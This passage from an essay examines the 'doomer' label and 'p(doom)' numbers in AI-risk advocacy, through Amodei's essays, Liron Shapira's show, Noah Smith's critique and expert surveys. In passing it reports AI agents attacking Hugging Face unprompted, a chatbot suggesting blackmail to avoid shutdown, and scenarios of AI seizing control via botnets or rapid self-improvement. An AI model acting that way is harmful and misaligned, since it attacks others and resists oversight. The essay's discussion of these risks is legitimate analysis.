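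Some people make the stronger claim that the word silences those who worry about AI, so that they decide not to speak at all rather than speak and be dismissed. For example, a junior official who has watched colleagues mock "doomers" might write a memo about fraud and leave out extinction, even if extinction worried her more.

The prominent cases suggest that the word doesn't silence people. Amodei said in July 2025 that many of his peers attacked him every time he spoke up, and that he would continue anyway. But he ran a company that he valued at about $60 billion, and he could withstand the attacks better than a junior official could. People whom the word has silenced are also hard to find, because they don't speak up. A good test would be an anonymous survey of what people believe about extinction and what they are willing to say about it at work. Without evidence like that, the claim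 that the word silences people is plausible but unproven. There is better evidence that it makes them easy to dismiss, from the way critics such as Sacks use it.

### Amodei's objection

On the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025, Amodei said he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer and say he wants to slow things down (transcript by The Singju Post, 2025). His father died in 2006 after a long illness, and within three or four years the cure rate for that illness rose from 50% to roughly 95%. Amodei concluded that people die when medical advances are delayed, and he hopes AI will bring many more cures. He said that the people who cheer for acceleration on Twitter and call him a doomer "completely lack any moral credibility".

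This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks Amodei doesn't care about the benefits of AI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, even found that Amodei's remarks had much in common with the techno-optimism of the investor Marc Andreessen, a leading accelerationist.

But someone can know exactly how valuable AI would be and still want to delay it. Roughly 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would immediately prevent all of those deaths. A year's delay would then result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If the delay also reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more lives in expectation than were lost, even ignoring future generations. So the death of Amodei's father is a good reason to take the harm from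 delay seriously, but it isn't enough to decide whether delay is worthwhile.

Amodei seems to have understood this, because later in the same interview he said he would advocate that the industry "slow down a lot" if the models got a few years ahead and people still had only the methods of 2025 for steering them. He said he was warning people about the risk "so that we don't have to slow down".

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei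 feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps:

- outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

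He said that "pacing" did not mean halting. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### What the change of mind shows

By September 2026, half of the taunt was true, since Amodei did want to slow things down. He could still have been honest, and even right, when he rejected the description in July 2025. He had said in advance what sort of situation would change his mind, and both of the reasons he later gave concern events after the interview.

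It also doesn't follow that he is now a doomer. The Blaze defines doomers as those who believe that AI will wipe out humanity, or is so likely to that research must halt, and he still opposes a halt. The loosest definition used at the party would have included him all along.

His change of mind does undermine the reasoning behind his anger. In the interview, he treated "he wants to slow things down" as something only a person without moral credibility would say of a man who understood the benefits of AI. Fourteen months later, he wanted to slow things down and still understood the benefits just as well. Other people could have combined the two earlier, and some had been called "doomers" for it for years.

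Amodei still thinks that calls to slow AI in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair argument against using the extra time for experiments, but a much weaker one against using it for laws and treaties, which governments can start to negotiate before a dangerous model exists. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei himself regretted in the same essay that "passing laws can take time" while AI was advancing very quickly.

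Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists less generous explanations of the essay, from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public) to the complaint that pacing was "nowhere near enough". The suspicion about the IPO has some basis, because the only step Anthropic committed to by itself in September was to admit the evaluators, and a slowdown across the industry would depend on its rivals. But Anthropic had already called for slower development worldwide in a blog post that Abrams (2026) mentioned in early July in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. So Amodei's essay was not a sudden reversal in the weeks before a sale, and people can judge whether AI is moving too fast without settling his motives.

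The charge he resented looks odd given how his rivals reacted. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. If wanting slower AI makes someone a doomer, then the heads of several companies racing to build AI are doomers too. Abrams had already come close to using the word that way, describing the language of top technology executives as "doomerism".

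### Amodei's own use of the word

Amodei denied being a doomer but didn't object to the word. "I'm not, but there are doomers out there," he told Kantrowitz, meaning people who say they know that there is no way to build AI safely. He called their arguments "a bunch of gobbledygook", and the idea that anyone could logically prove such a thing seemed like nonsense to him. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* noted that he was equally scornful of business leaders who dismiss safety concerns as a bid to control the industry.

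This definition probably doesn't fit the people he likely had in mind. Yudkowsky's camp thinks extinction is very likely, which is different from claiming to have proved it. Someone can believe that current methods of controlling AI would fail on a superintelligence without believing that every possible method must fail.

Amodei also agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about more than his tone suggests. In the same interview, he said that if much more powerful models arrived and people had only the alignment techniques of 2025 (methods for getting AI systems to do what people intend), he would tell everyone, including China, to stop building them. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. They differ with him on whether the techniques will improve in time. Amodei saw "absolutely no evidence" that AI was impossible to control and thought that Anthropic had become better at controlling each new model,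 while Yudkowsky's camp expects such progress to fall far short of what a superintelligence would require. Both sides could learn from arguing about this, and calling one side "doomers" adds nothing to the argument.

Amodei later broadened the definition. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. Few people in the AI debate believe doom is inevitable. The charge of quasi-religious thinking is about someone's manner, and it is hard to rebut because almost anyone who speaks about extinction with strong feeling could seem quasi-religious to a listener who disagrees. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, credited Amodei with trying to be helpful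 but accused him of "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly".

In his November essay, Amodei also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices companies and societies make. He is right, but Yudkowsky and Soares would not disagree, because they are not fatalists.

An advocate who says "I'm not a doomer, but they are" may well protect his reputation, but he also confirms to critics that the word fairly describes some people. Those people then have to dispute the definition or accept the label.

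## Why do other advocates call themselves doomers?

Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur, accepts the label. He has read Yudkowsky since 2007 and puts p(doom) at about 50%. Since 2024 he has hosted Doom Debates, a YouTube show and podcast where he asks guests why they are less worried than he is. He calls himself a doomer sometimes as a plain description, sometimes as a joke, and sometimes in defiance of people who use the word to mock him.

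### Description, joke and defiance

Shapira matter-of-factly calls himself "a longtime AI doomer" at the start of Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*. He applies the word just as plainly to other people and other dangers. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview from mid-2026, he called himself a "nuclear doomer" because he thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age. (If the risk stays constant, that comes to about 40% over 50 years.) He also called Geoffrey Hinton an AI doomer based on a 20% estimate. So he uses "doomer" for people who think a catastrophe is alarmingly likely, even if they don't expect it to happen.

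People who call themselves doomers don't have to give up, either. Shapira has children and saves for retirement, although he spends a little more now than he otherwise would. In most of the futures where he imagines humanity surviving, people paused AI or never built a superintelligence, so he has reason to campaign.

More recently, the programmer and blogger Fernando Borretti (2026) explained in *The Education of a Doomer* "how and why I went from AI optimist to AI doomer". He used to assume that new jobs would replace the ones machines took. He now thinks that an AI better and cheaper than people at everything might leave them with no work to do, and that a state that didn't need their work would have little reason to support them. He had also hoped that engineers would learn to control AI by trial and error, as they do with other machines. He lost that hope as companies relied more on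 reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. He thinks this made models more capable but also harder to understand and more likely to misbehave.

Borretti's more unusual fear is that people will willingly hand over control because AI seems wiser than they are. He has noticed people treating ChatGPT as an oracle, and he once read a paper against using language models in mathematics and concluded that a language model had written it. These observations are good evidence that people will let AI write for them, but weaker evidence that they will let it govern them, since people who are lazy about writing can still care who controls the army.

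The jokes are mostly Shapira's. When he asks a guest for a p(doom), robots sing "What's your P(Doom)?", and the show's listings include a trademark sign with the question. He sits in front of a fire, beside a figurine of a dog pulling a lever. The dog resembles the one in the "This is fine" cartoon, and Shapira says it represents him. He has dressed as a policeman, the "Logic Cop", to arrest bad arguments. The show has a merchandise store, and paying subscribers get a free T-shirt.

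The running joke with the most work to do is the "Doom Train", which was nearly the name of the show. Each stop is a reason to stop worrying, and a guest who accepts the reason gets off. In Shapira's *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a joint episode with the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, he went through the main stops:

- superintelligence may be a very long way off;
- it may not be possible to be much cleverer than Einstein;
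- a very intelligent AI might become moral by itself;
- an AI might have no reason to seek power;
- engineers might solve the control problem as they go along.

The economist Robin Hanson gets off at the first stop, because he can imagine another century without superintelligence.

The train is a good way to find out where two people disagree, but it makes doom look more likely than a guest's answers imply. Suppose a guest rejects each of these five reassurances with 80% confidence, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all five fail is then only about 33%. To reach Shapira's 50%, the guest would need about 87% confidence at every stop. Shapira can answer that there is more than one route to disaster, and he calls the train a "latticework" of arguments. Debating a series of rationalists at a live event in Berkeley in June 2026, he argued that the outcome would be lethal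 even if people managed to align the first superintelligences (Shapira, in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*). But the train doesn't fit that argument, because passengers who get off at the last stop still aren't safe.

Advocates can joke about extinction without accepting the insult "doomer". The X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes takes its name from Yudkowsky's half-joking alternative to the term "AI safety". His alternative describes what people worried about AI want rather than what they expect.

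Shapira defiantly adopts language that other people use against him. He knows that some people think "What's your P(Doom)?" cheapens the subject and that others ask it to mock doomers. "Let's make that the slogan of the show," he decided. He kept the label under much more serious pressure after the attack on Sam Altman's home, when OpenAI's Chris Lehane was blaming "doomers" for incendiary rhetoric. In the notes to an episode of *Doom Debates!* about Yudkowsky's alleged calls for violence, he still used the term "AI doomers" when explaining why they were not calling for it. Shapira's use is reappropriation in the strict sense, but Borretti's probably isn't, because he uses "doomer" in his title as an ordinary name for what he has become.

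### Fear on purpose

Shapira explained his tone in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (2026), a talk to the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make videos about AI. He said he used to "hate-listen" to podcasts on which people such as Marc Andreessen dismissed the danger while the host nodded along. He had already argued with accelerationists on Twitter, led chants through a megaphone at protests and put the doomer case on *Dr. Phil*. He started his own show to hit back. "The doomers are getting a voice," he said, using the word as though it needed no defence.

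He also wants people to be frightened. "Fearmongering gets a bad rap," he told The Bayesian Conspiracy. He thinks the world has too little "calibrated fear", meaning fear in proportion to the danger. He compared it to a fever, which is unpleasant but helps the body fight an infection, and he thinks humanity has the infection without the fever. In his view, a frightened public would regulate the AI companies.

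Eneasz Brodski, one of the hosts, had seen people fall into deep depression after they accepted the arguments for doom. Shapira asked whether he would snap his fingers to give 95% of the world's population a 95% p(doom). "Honestly, I might not," Brodski said. He would have preferred a milder worry that people could live with for years. Shapira called this "recoil exaggeration", the mistake of worrying more about the kick of a gun than about what the bullet will hit. He also suspected that many of the first people to take an interest in doom were already looking for something to despair about, so the wider public would cope better. That is plausible, and Brodski partly agreed, but neither had any figures.

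The other host, Steven Zuber, made the stronger objection. He argued that the harm fear does is worth putting up with if you can act on it, but most people can't do anything about AI. Shapira's advice to his viewers doesn't do much to answer this, because he is less clear about what to do than about why to be afraid. When one of the Frame fellows asked what the audience was supposed to do, he suggested writing to Congress, protesting and talking to friends, and said that sharing the show was among the most efficient steps. He admitted that he didn't know which action mattered most.

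### Reasons for using the word

Critics can't expose an advocate as a doomer if he already calls himself one. Shapira hosts a show called Doom Debates, so his guests have to go straight to the arguments. Many who disagree with him have been willing to do so, including Hanson, Gary Marcus and Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI policy. But the people Shapira most wants to question have ignored him. He says he has invited Altman and Amodei and heard nothing, and that only about 10% of the public invitations he posts on X succeed. The name may put some people off, or they may see no advantage in being cross-examined on a small show. Adopting the label also helps only against critics who think they are revealing something, and it doesn't answer David Sacks's complaint that the doomers are wrong.

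Another argument is that the label signals candour, because people who accept an embarrassing name probably mean what they say. The strength of this evidence depends on how much they risk by using the name. A government adviser who called herself a doomer at work would be risking her career, so her colleagues would have good reason to think her sincere. Shapira risks much less. He has his own company, says he cares less than most people what others think of him, and raises money from viewers who share his worry. He is very likely sincere, but his use of the label adds little evidence of that.

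Candour also requires saying what you believe. At the end of his talk, Shapira urged the fellows to "make it okay to acknowledge the truth that we're doomed". But he puts the chance of that at about 50% and thinks a pause could lower it, so he doesn't believe that we're doomed in the ordinary sense of the words. "We may well be doomed, and we can still prevent it" would be closer to his view and harder for a critic to mistake for fatalism.

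"Doomer" is short and memorable, and it fits in a title more easily than "AI risk advocate". Most groups that want attention accept some inaccuracy to get a good name. "Doomer" is fairly inaccurate because it covers two very different catastrophes. Shapira thinks the most likely one is sudden, with an AI improving itself and taking control within days or weeks, while Borretti writes about people slowly giving their power away. The two would require different policies, and a reader who knows only that both men are doomers will probably imagine the sudden one.

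One argument for using the word is that it lets others admit to the same worry. "It's literally like you can't even say it," Shapira told the fellows. Doom Debates' fundraising page, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, says the show lowers the risk by building "common knowledge" that experts, leaders and famous people take superintelligence seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without common knowledge, people who privately share a worry may not speak about it.

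Suppose ten officials in an office are all worried about extinction. One is willing to say so first, another will say so once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who is waiting for nine. All ten end up speaking if the first official does. If that official keeps quiet, the others do too, and each of them may conclude that the other nine are unconcerned. A single outspoken doomer could therefore lead many others to voice their concern.

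But the officials need to hear someone admit to the worry, whether or not that person uses the word "doomer". If the boldest official says "I'm a doomer", the next may even decide that agreeing means joining a group, and wait for more people to speak up first. Hinton can say that AI might kill everyone without calling himself anything, and a nervous official will find his example easier to follow. The fundraising page itself relies on famous people "of every kind" taking part, and most of them are not doomers. This argument is a good reason to speak openly about extinction but a fairly poor reason to call oneself a doomer.

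Another worry is that people who proudly call themselves doomers will find it hard to stop being doomers. Shapira is better than most at discussing this. He praises guests who change their minds, and since starting the show he has changed his own about unemployment, which he used to dismiss and now thinks could gradually erode people's economic power. But that change made him more worried, so it didn't strain his identity or his relations with his donors. He asks viewers who want to be "mission partners" to give at least $1,000, and it would be awkward to tell them that the mission had turned out to be less urgent. He has said that he would be glad if the subject faded away, because that would lower his p(doom). He may well mean it, but his willingness to become less worried has not yet been tested in public.

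### How many people are watching

By his own account, Shapira had 150,000 YouTube subscribers in February 2026, each video got about 2,000 hours of viewing, and advertisements brought in $400 a month. The subscriber and viewing figures are hard to reconcile. The *Doom Debates!* podcast listing shows 167 episodes and roughly 230 hours of audio, or about 83 minutes an episode. At that length, 2,000 hours equals about 1,450 people watching to the end, or 1% of the subscribers. Either very few subscribers watch the show or the subscriber figure is wrong.

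In the earlier episode with The Bayesian Conspiracy, he said that viewing of the show had just passed 30,000 hours a month and was doubling about every three months. At 2,000 hours each, one or two new videos a week would total 9,000 to 17,000 hours a month. Old episodes could make up the rest of the 30,000, but there is no sign in these figures that viewing has since doubled several more times.

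The viewers are also unusual, since 96% are men. Shapira hopes that once the show is popular, lawmakers will decide that it "represents the people", but he told the fellows that it was perhaps 1% of where it needed to be.

Even much larger numbers would be weak evidence of persuasion. Viewers may already have agreed with Shapira, or may watch because they enjoy an argument. Guests rarely change their views. He told The Bayesian Conspiracy that his "greatest victory" was a guest whose estimate of the risk had risen by 5 percentage points. A better test would be to ask new viewers what they believe before an episode and again a month later, and to compare them with similar people who hadn't watched.

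Two cases reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer show that a video can attract many viewers without necessarily persuading them. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it got 10 million views. Frightening words attract an audience, but the change of title doesn't show what the audience came to believe. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that got 1.8 million views, yet Hank Green, the channel's star, said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". If the message didn't convince Green, who was paid to present it, the view count can't show that it convinced his viewers.

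### Noah Smith's criticism

The economist Noah Smith returned to Shapira's show in March 2026 for *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* and said his estimate of the risk had risen about tenfold, to roughly 10%. He still thought a superintelligence was unlikely to kill everyone, but he had become much more afraid that somebody, perhaps an angry teenager, would tell AI agents to design a deadly virus and order it from a laboratory. He also said that Shapira and Yudkowsky's record in getting governments to adopt AI safety policy was "nil", and that they were failing because they talked to officials as they would to commenters on LessWrong.

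Smith's reason was that governments don't take drastic action against something that has never happened. Anyone could have worked out that fertilizer was explosive, but the authorities began to watch who bought it only after Timothy McVeigh used it in a bomb. Before September 11, people had warned for years that someone might fly a plane into a building. Smith therefore argued that even if Yudkowsky were completely right, explaining superintelligence more clearly would make officials less likely to act. He thought advocates should decide which policy they want and then warn officials about a danger they can picture, such as bioterrorism using existing AI agents.

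Shapira replied that Smith might be right about how to talk to officials, but that his own job was different. He thought almost everyone's estimate of the risk was far too low, and he didn't see how governments could reach a good policy while people disagreed so much about the danger. He asked why Smith was advising him on how to promote policies that Smith would presumably dislike. Smith said that 10% was easily high enough to justify drastic action, and Shapira agreed that for now they were more or less on the same side. Shapira also said that some people in Washington supported MIRI's message but weren't yet comfortable saying so publicly.

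This doesn't really answer the charge, because Shapira pointed to private sympathy and didn't name a law or regulation that the doomers had brought about. He also admitted that he doesn't talk to people in Washington much. His best defence is that public opinion comes first and policy later. That would make "nil" an unfair score for a show less than two years old, but not for Yudkowsky, who has been advocating for two decades.

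Smith's rule is also too strong. In 1967 governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before anyone had put one there. They gave up little by agreeing, so he may still be right about measures that require large sacrifices, such as a halt to AI development. But Smith himself had just become frightened of an AI-designed plague, which has never happened, after watching what AI agents could do, reading forecasts and arguing with chatbots. At least some people can therefore be persuaded before a disaster happens.

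His advice has a further problem for anyone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger. An official who worries about bioterrorism may respond by requiring laboratories to check who orders what. That would be worth doing, but it wouldn't restrain a superintelligence. The two fears lead to the same policy only if the official decides to slow the development of powerful AI agents.

Smith was criticizing the message, but one of his remarks also applies to the word "doomer". He said that when he talks to people in Washington about AI, they begin by asking, "You're not with the Yudkowsky people, are you?" Shapira's remark about silent supporters suggests that not everyone there feels this way. Still, an official who asks that question wants to know which group a visitor belongs to before hearing the argument. Calling yourself a doomer might end the meeting with that official, whereas on Doom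 Debates it establishes which side you are on so that the argument can start.

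## What did "p(doom)" do to the movement's image?

The question Shapira's robots sing is about 15 years older than his show. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write "p(doom)", in a comment on LessWrong in May 2009. He borrowed the notation from probability theory, where p(x) means the probability of x. For more than a decade the expression was shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers, who were used to putting numbers on their beliefs and seldom had to explain why.

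That changed in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public about AI. Journalists asked scientists, executives and officials for their p(doom). Bengio said about 20%, and Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said about 15%. In July, Fast Company offered to show readers how to calculate their own. In December, Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote a column about p(doom) headlined "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric".

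Insiders had always used the expression partly as a dark joke, and the joke spread. By early 2024, people at AI parties around San Francisco were starting conversations with "What's your p(doom)?" That year, the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

In September 2026, p(doom) made headlines. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, supported him by putting the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The next day, Scribner (2026) reported in the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) were rising.

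The expression names only the bad outcome. Someone who says "my p(doom) is 10%" thinks humanity has a 90% chance of survival, but the listener hears "doom". The Irish Times joked about this by offering readers the cheering news that humans had an almost 90% chance of still existing in 2030. Advocates could have exchanged the same information by asking one another for a chance of survival, and that wording would not have led anyone to call them "doomers".

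Published lists of people's p(doom) numbers probably made the advocates look even stranger, because the extreme numbers are the most entertaining. The lists run from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at less than 0.01%, to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose range goes up to 99.999999%. The entries aren't really comparable, though the lists look like rankings. Shane Legg's 5–50% comes from a 2011 interview on LessWrong. Hinton has given one number above 50%, based on his own reading of the arguments, and another of 10–20%, which takes account of everything, including the people who disagree with him.

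### Four honest answers

Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century. If someone does, she thinks there is a 25% chance that people will permanently lose control, and if they lose control, a 40% chance that they will die out. Suppose also that she sees no other route to either disaster and expects each to follow quickly. Her p(doom) is 20% if an interviewer asks about permanent loss of control and 8% if the interviewer asks about extinction.

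| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| If someone builds superintelligence, how likely is permanent loss of control? | 25% |
| How likely is permanent loss of control this century? | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% |
| If someone builds superintelligence, how likely is extinction? | 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% |
| How likely is extinction this century? | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 8% |

She can give all four answers without changing her mind. A campaigner could quote the 25% and an AI company the 8%, and neither would be misquoting her. If she thought superintelligence was 20% likely instead of 80%, the range would be wider, from 25% down to 2%. A "doomer" and a "sceptic" may therefore agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be and disagree only about whether anyone will build it.

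A reader who replied to Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* described a conversation in which two people use the term differently. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that people will probably lose control of the future. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction, and adds that AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that he is an optimist, but Bob puts loss of control at 95% and finds it acceptable. They should be arguing about whether human control matters, but because of the numbers they think they disagree about what will happen.

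Real figures are no easier to rank. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from AI researchers. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is the highest, but he may not be the most pessimistic of the three. If he thought regulation or a slowdown was 90% likely, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be only 7%.

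The meaning of "doom" varies as much as the dates and conditions do. Amodei's 25%, from September 2025, was for things going "really, really badly". In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. The Independent ran the larger number under the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 out of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030. A million deaths, about one eight-thousandth of humanity, or a loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic, so these estimates do not amount to a p(doom) far above Hubinger's.

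People also drop the conditions on estimates when they repeat them. Hubinger's 10% covered the next ten years, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortened this to "this decade", and The Irish Times shortened it to the time until the next football World Cup, in 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% by the summer of 2030.

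Both sides misreport what these estimates measure. In January 2024 the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* reported a survey of AI researchers as though they had estimated the risk if superintelligence arrived. The survey question had no such condition, and it covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. In the autumn of 2026 Aaron Scher of MIRI told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median researcher saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He had left out disempowerment too. MIRI has been thinking about AI risk for over 20 years, so if its staff leave out part of the definition, journalists probably will too.

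### King's case against the number

King posted his argument on LessWrong on 1 January 2024. His first complaint was about ambiguity, and the other two were about image. He labelled the post "complete speculation", informed mainly by arguing on Twitter.

He thought the number was bad rhetoric because most people find it odd to put a probability on an event that has never happened. Advocates were already asking them to believe something odd about AI, and adding the number made both easier to reject. Accelerationists would reply that the number was made up, and the advocate would then have to defend probability theory before getting back to AI. King pointed out that people had warned about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without making probabilities the centre of the argument. He advised saying "It's risky" to a general audience, and getting people used to percentages on harmless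 subjects, such as whether they will go to a party.

Climate campaigners also use numbers, such as the 1.5-degree limit on warming, but unlike p(doom), warming can be measured.

King's other complaint was that p(doom) had become a shibboleth, a term that members of a group use to recognize one another. Advocates cheered when somebody powerful used it. Some quoted a high number to show that they belonged, and King remembered a Twitter joke that too low a number could get you turned away from the effective altruists' cuddle pile. King also thought the number helped turn "doomers" into a single group that critics could dismiss "as soon as one of them makes a bad argument", and that a "pithy" insult would always beat a complicated philosophical case.

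One reader objected that believing AI may well kill everyone is a far stronger sign of belonging to the movement than using any piece of notation. That may have been true once, but the belief is now too common to identify members. About half of the AI researchers in the latest large survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, and most of them have presumably had no contact with the movement's social scene. Saying "p(doom)" still suggests that the speaker knows people in that scene.

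King's claim that the number is "extremely ineffective" has held up less well. In September 2026, Hubinger's "more than 10%" made headlines within days. According to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, politicians, major news organizations and the singer Sheryl Crow reacted with alarm. But the number wasn't the only reason his warning drew attention. He worked for the company he was warning about, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and he had also written plainly that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill all humans. He gave a deadline and named the outcome, which is roughly what King recommends for people who understand probability. The episode suggests that a number doesn't have to put the public off, but it doesn't show that the bare question "What's your p(doom)?" is effective.

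### What a number is good for

Words can be just as ambiguous as numbers, and their ambiguity is harder to notice. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 American adults that the research firm Public First carried out for Politico on 13–15 September. Asked about the risk in words, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. One person may mean 1% by "moderate" and another 30%, and they would want very different policies. If they had given numbers, they could at least have found out that they disagreed.

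Giving a number can also embarrass the person who gives it, which is useful. Anyone can check Shapira's "we're doomed" against his published 50%. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to more than 80% in roughly two years. Because he gave both figures, people can ask him what he learned in between, which they couldn't do if he had only ever called AI "extremely dangerous".

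Another of King's readers doubted that advocates could avoid numbers. People who are told that AI is risky will reply that every technology is risky and we are still here. The obvious answer is that some risks are much larger than others, but it is hard to say how much larger without a probability. King conceded this but said advocates should wait until the other person brings it up.

A sceptic in the same discussion argued that these guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so any p(doom) means "somewhere between 0% and 100%". Multiplying 10% by ten does give 100%, but another reader pointed out that this is the wrong way to adjust a probability. It works better to multiply the odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so ten times those odds is 10 to 9, or 53%, and a tenth of them is 1 to 90, or about 1%. Someone who says 10% and may be wrong by a factor of ten is therefore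 giving a range of about 1% to 53%, which is vague but still excludes both LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates.

Advocates would lose little by giving their estimates without the term "p(doom)". "I think there's a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036" takes a few seconds longer to say than "my p(doom) is 10%", but it specifies an outcome and a date, so it can be compared with other people's estimates.

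### What people say when researchers ask them

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, also hosted some of the dinner parties where guests asked each other for their p(doom). *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, covers the survey's fourth round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them.

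The general question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The woman with four answers puts extinction this century at 8%, but she would have to say 20% here, or slightly more because the question has no deadline.

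Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered critics of the 2023 survey who thought the question's framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the method partly by saying that different versions of the question got similar answers. In 2023, for example, the mean estimate was 16.2% with no deadline and 14.4% for the next 100 years.

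That consistency is a little less reassuring than it looks. Perhaps most of the researchers thought that nearly all the danger would come within a century, but they may also have been reporting a general level of worry with little attention to the details. Their answers about dates suggest that wording can matter a great deal. In the 2024 round, the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same chance of automating every occupation at 2098. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts doesn't claim to know the reason.

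Portfolio also reports AI Impacts' cautions about its survey. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to, and the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent survey by the publication Cybernews, conducted from 1 to 9 October 2026, in which 30.4% of AI researchers found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 103 people took part, and "major risk" is a vague term.

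Answers depend heavily on who is in the room.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, results published in 2023 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI, no deadline | 10% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
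| Audience before a public event at Harvard | Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI | 40–60% |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records. The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes the gap between the audience and AI researchers partly to self-selection, since people worried about extinction are more likely to attend an evening event about it. The audience also answered a slightly different question, and did so by ticking ranges.

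The 59 people in the third row are close to being the movement's leadership, and their median is 25%, far below Yudkowsky's often-quoted figure of 95% or more. A newspaper reader who knew only the famous p(doom) numbers would probably think the movement's leaders were much gloomier than they are.

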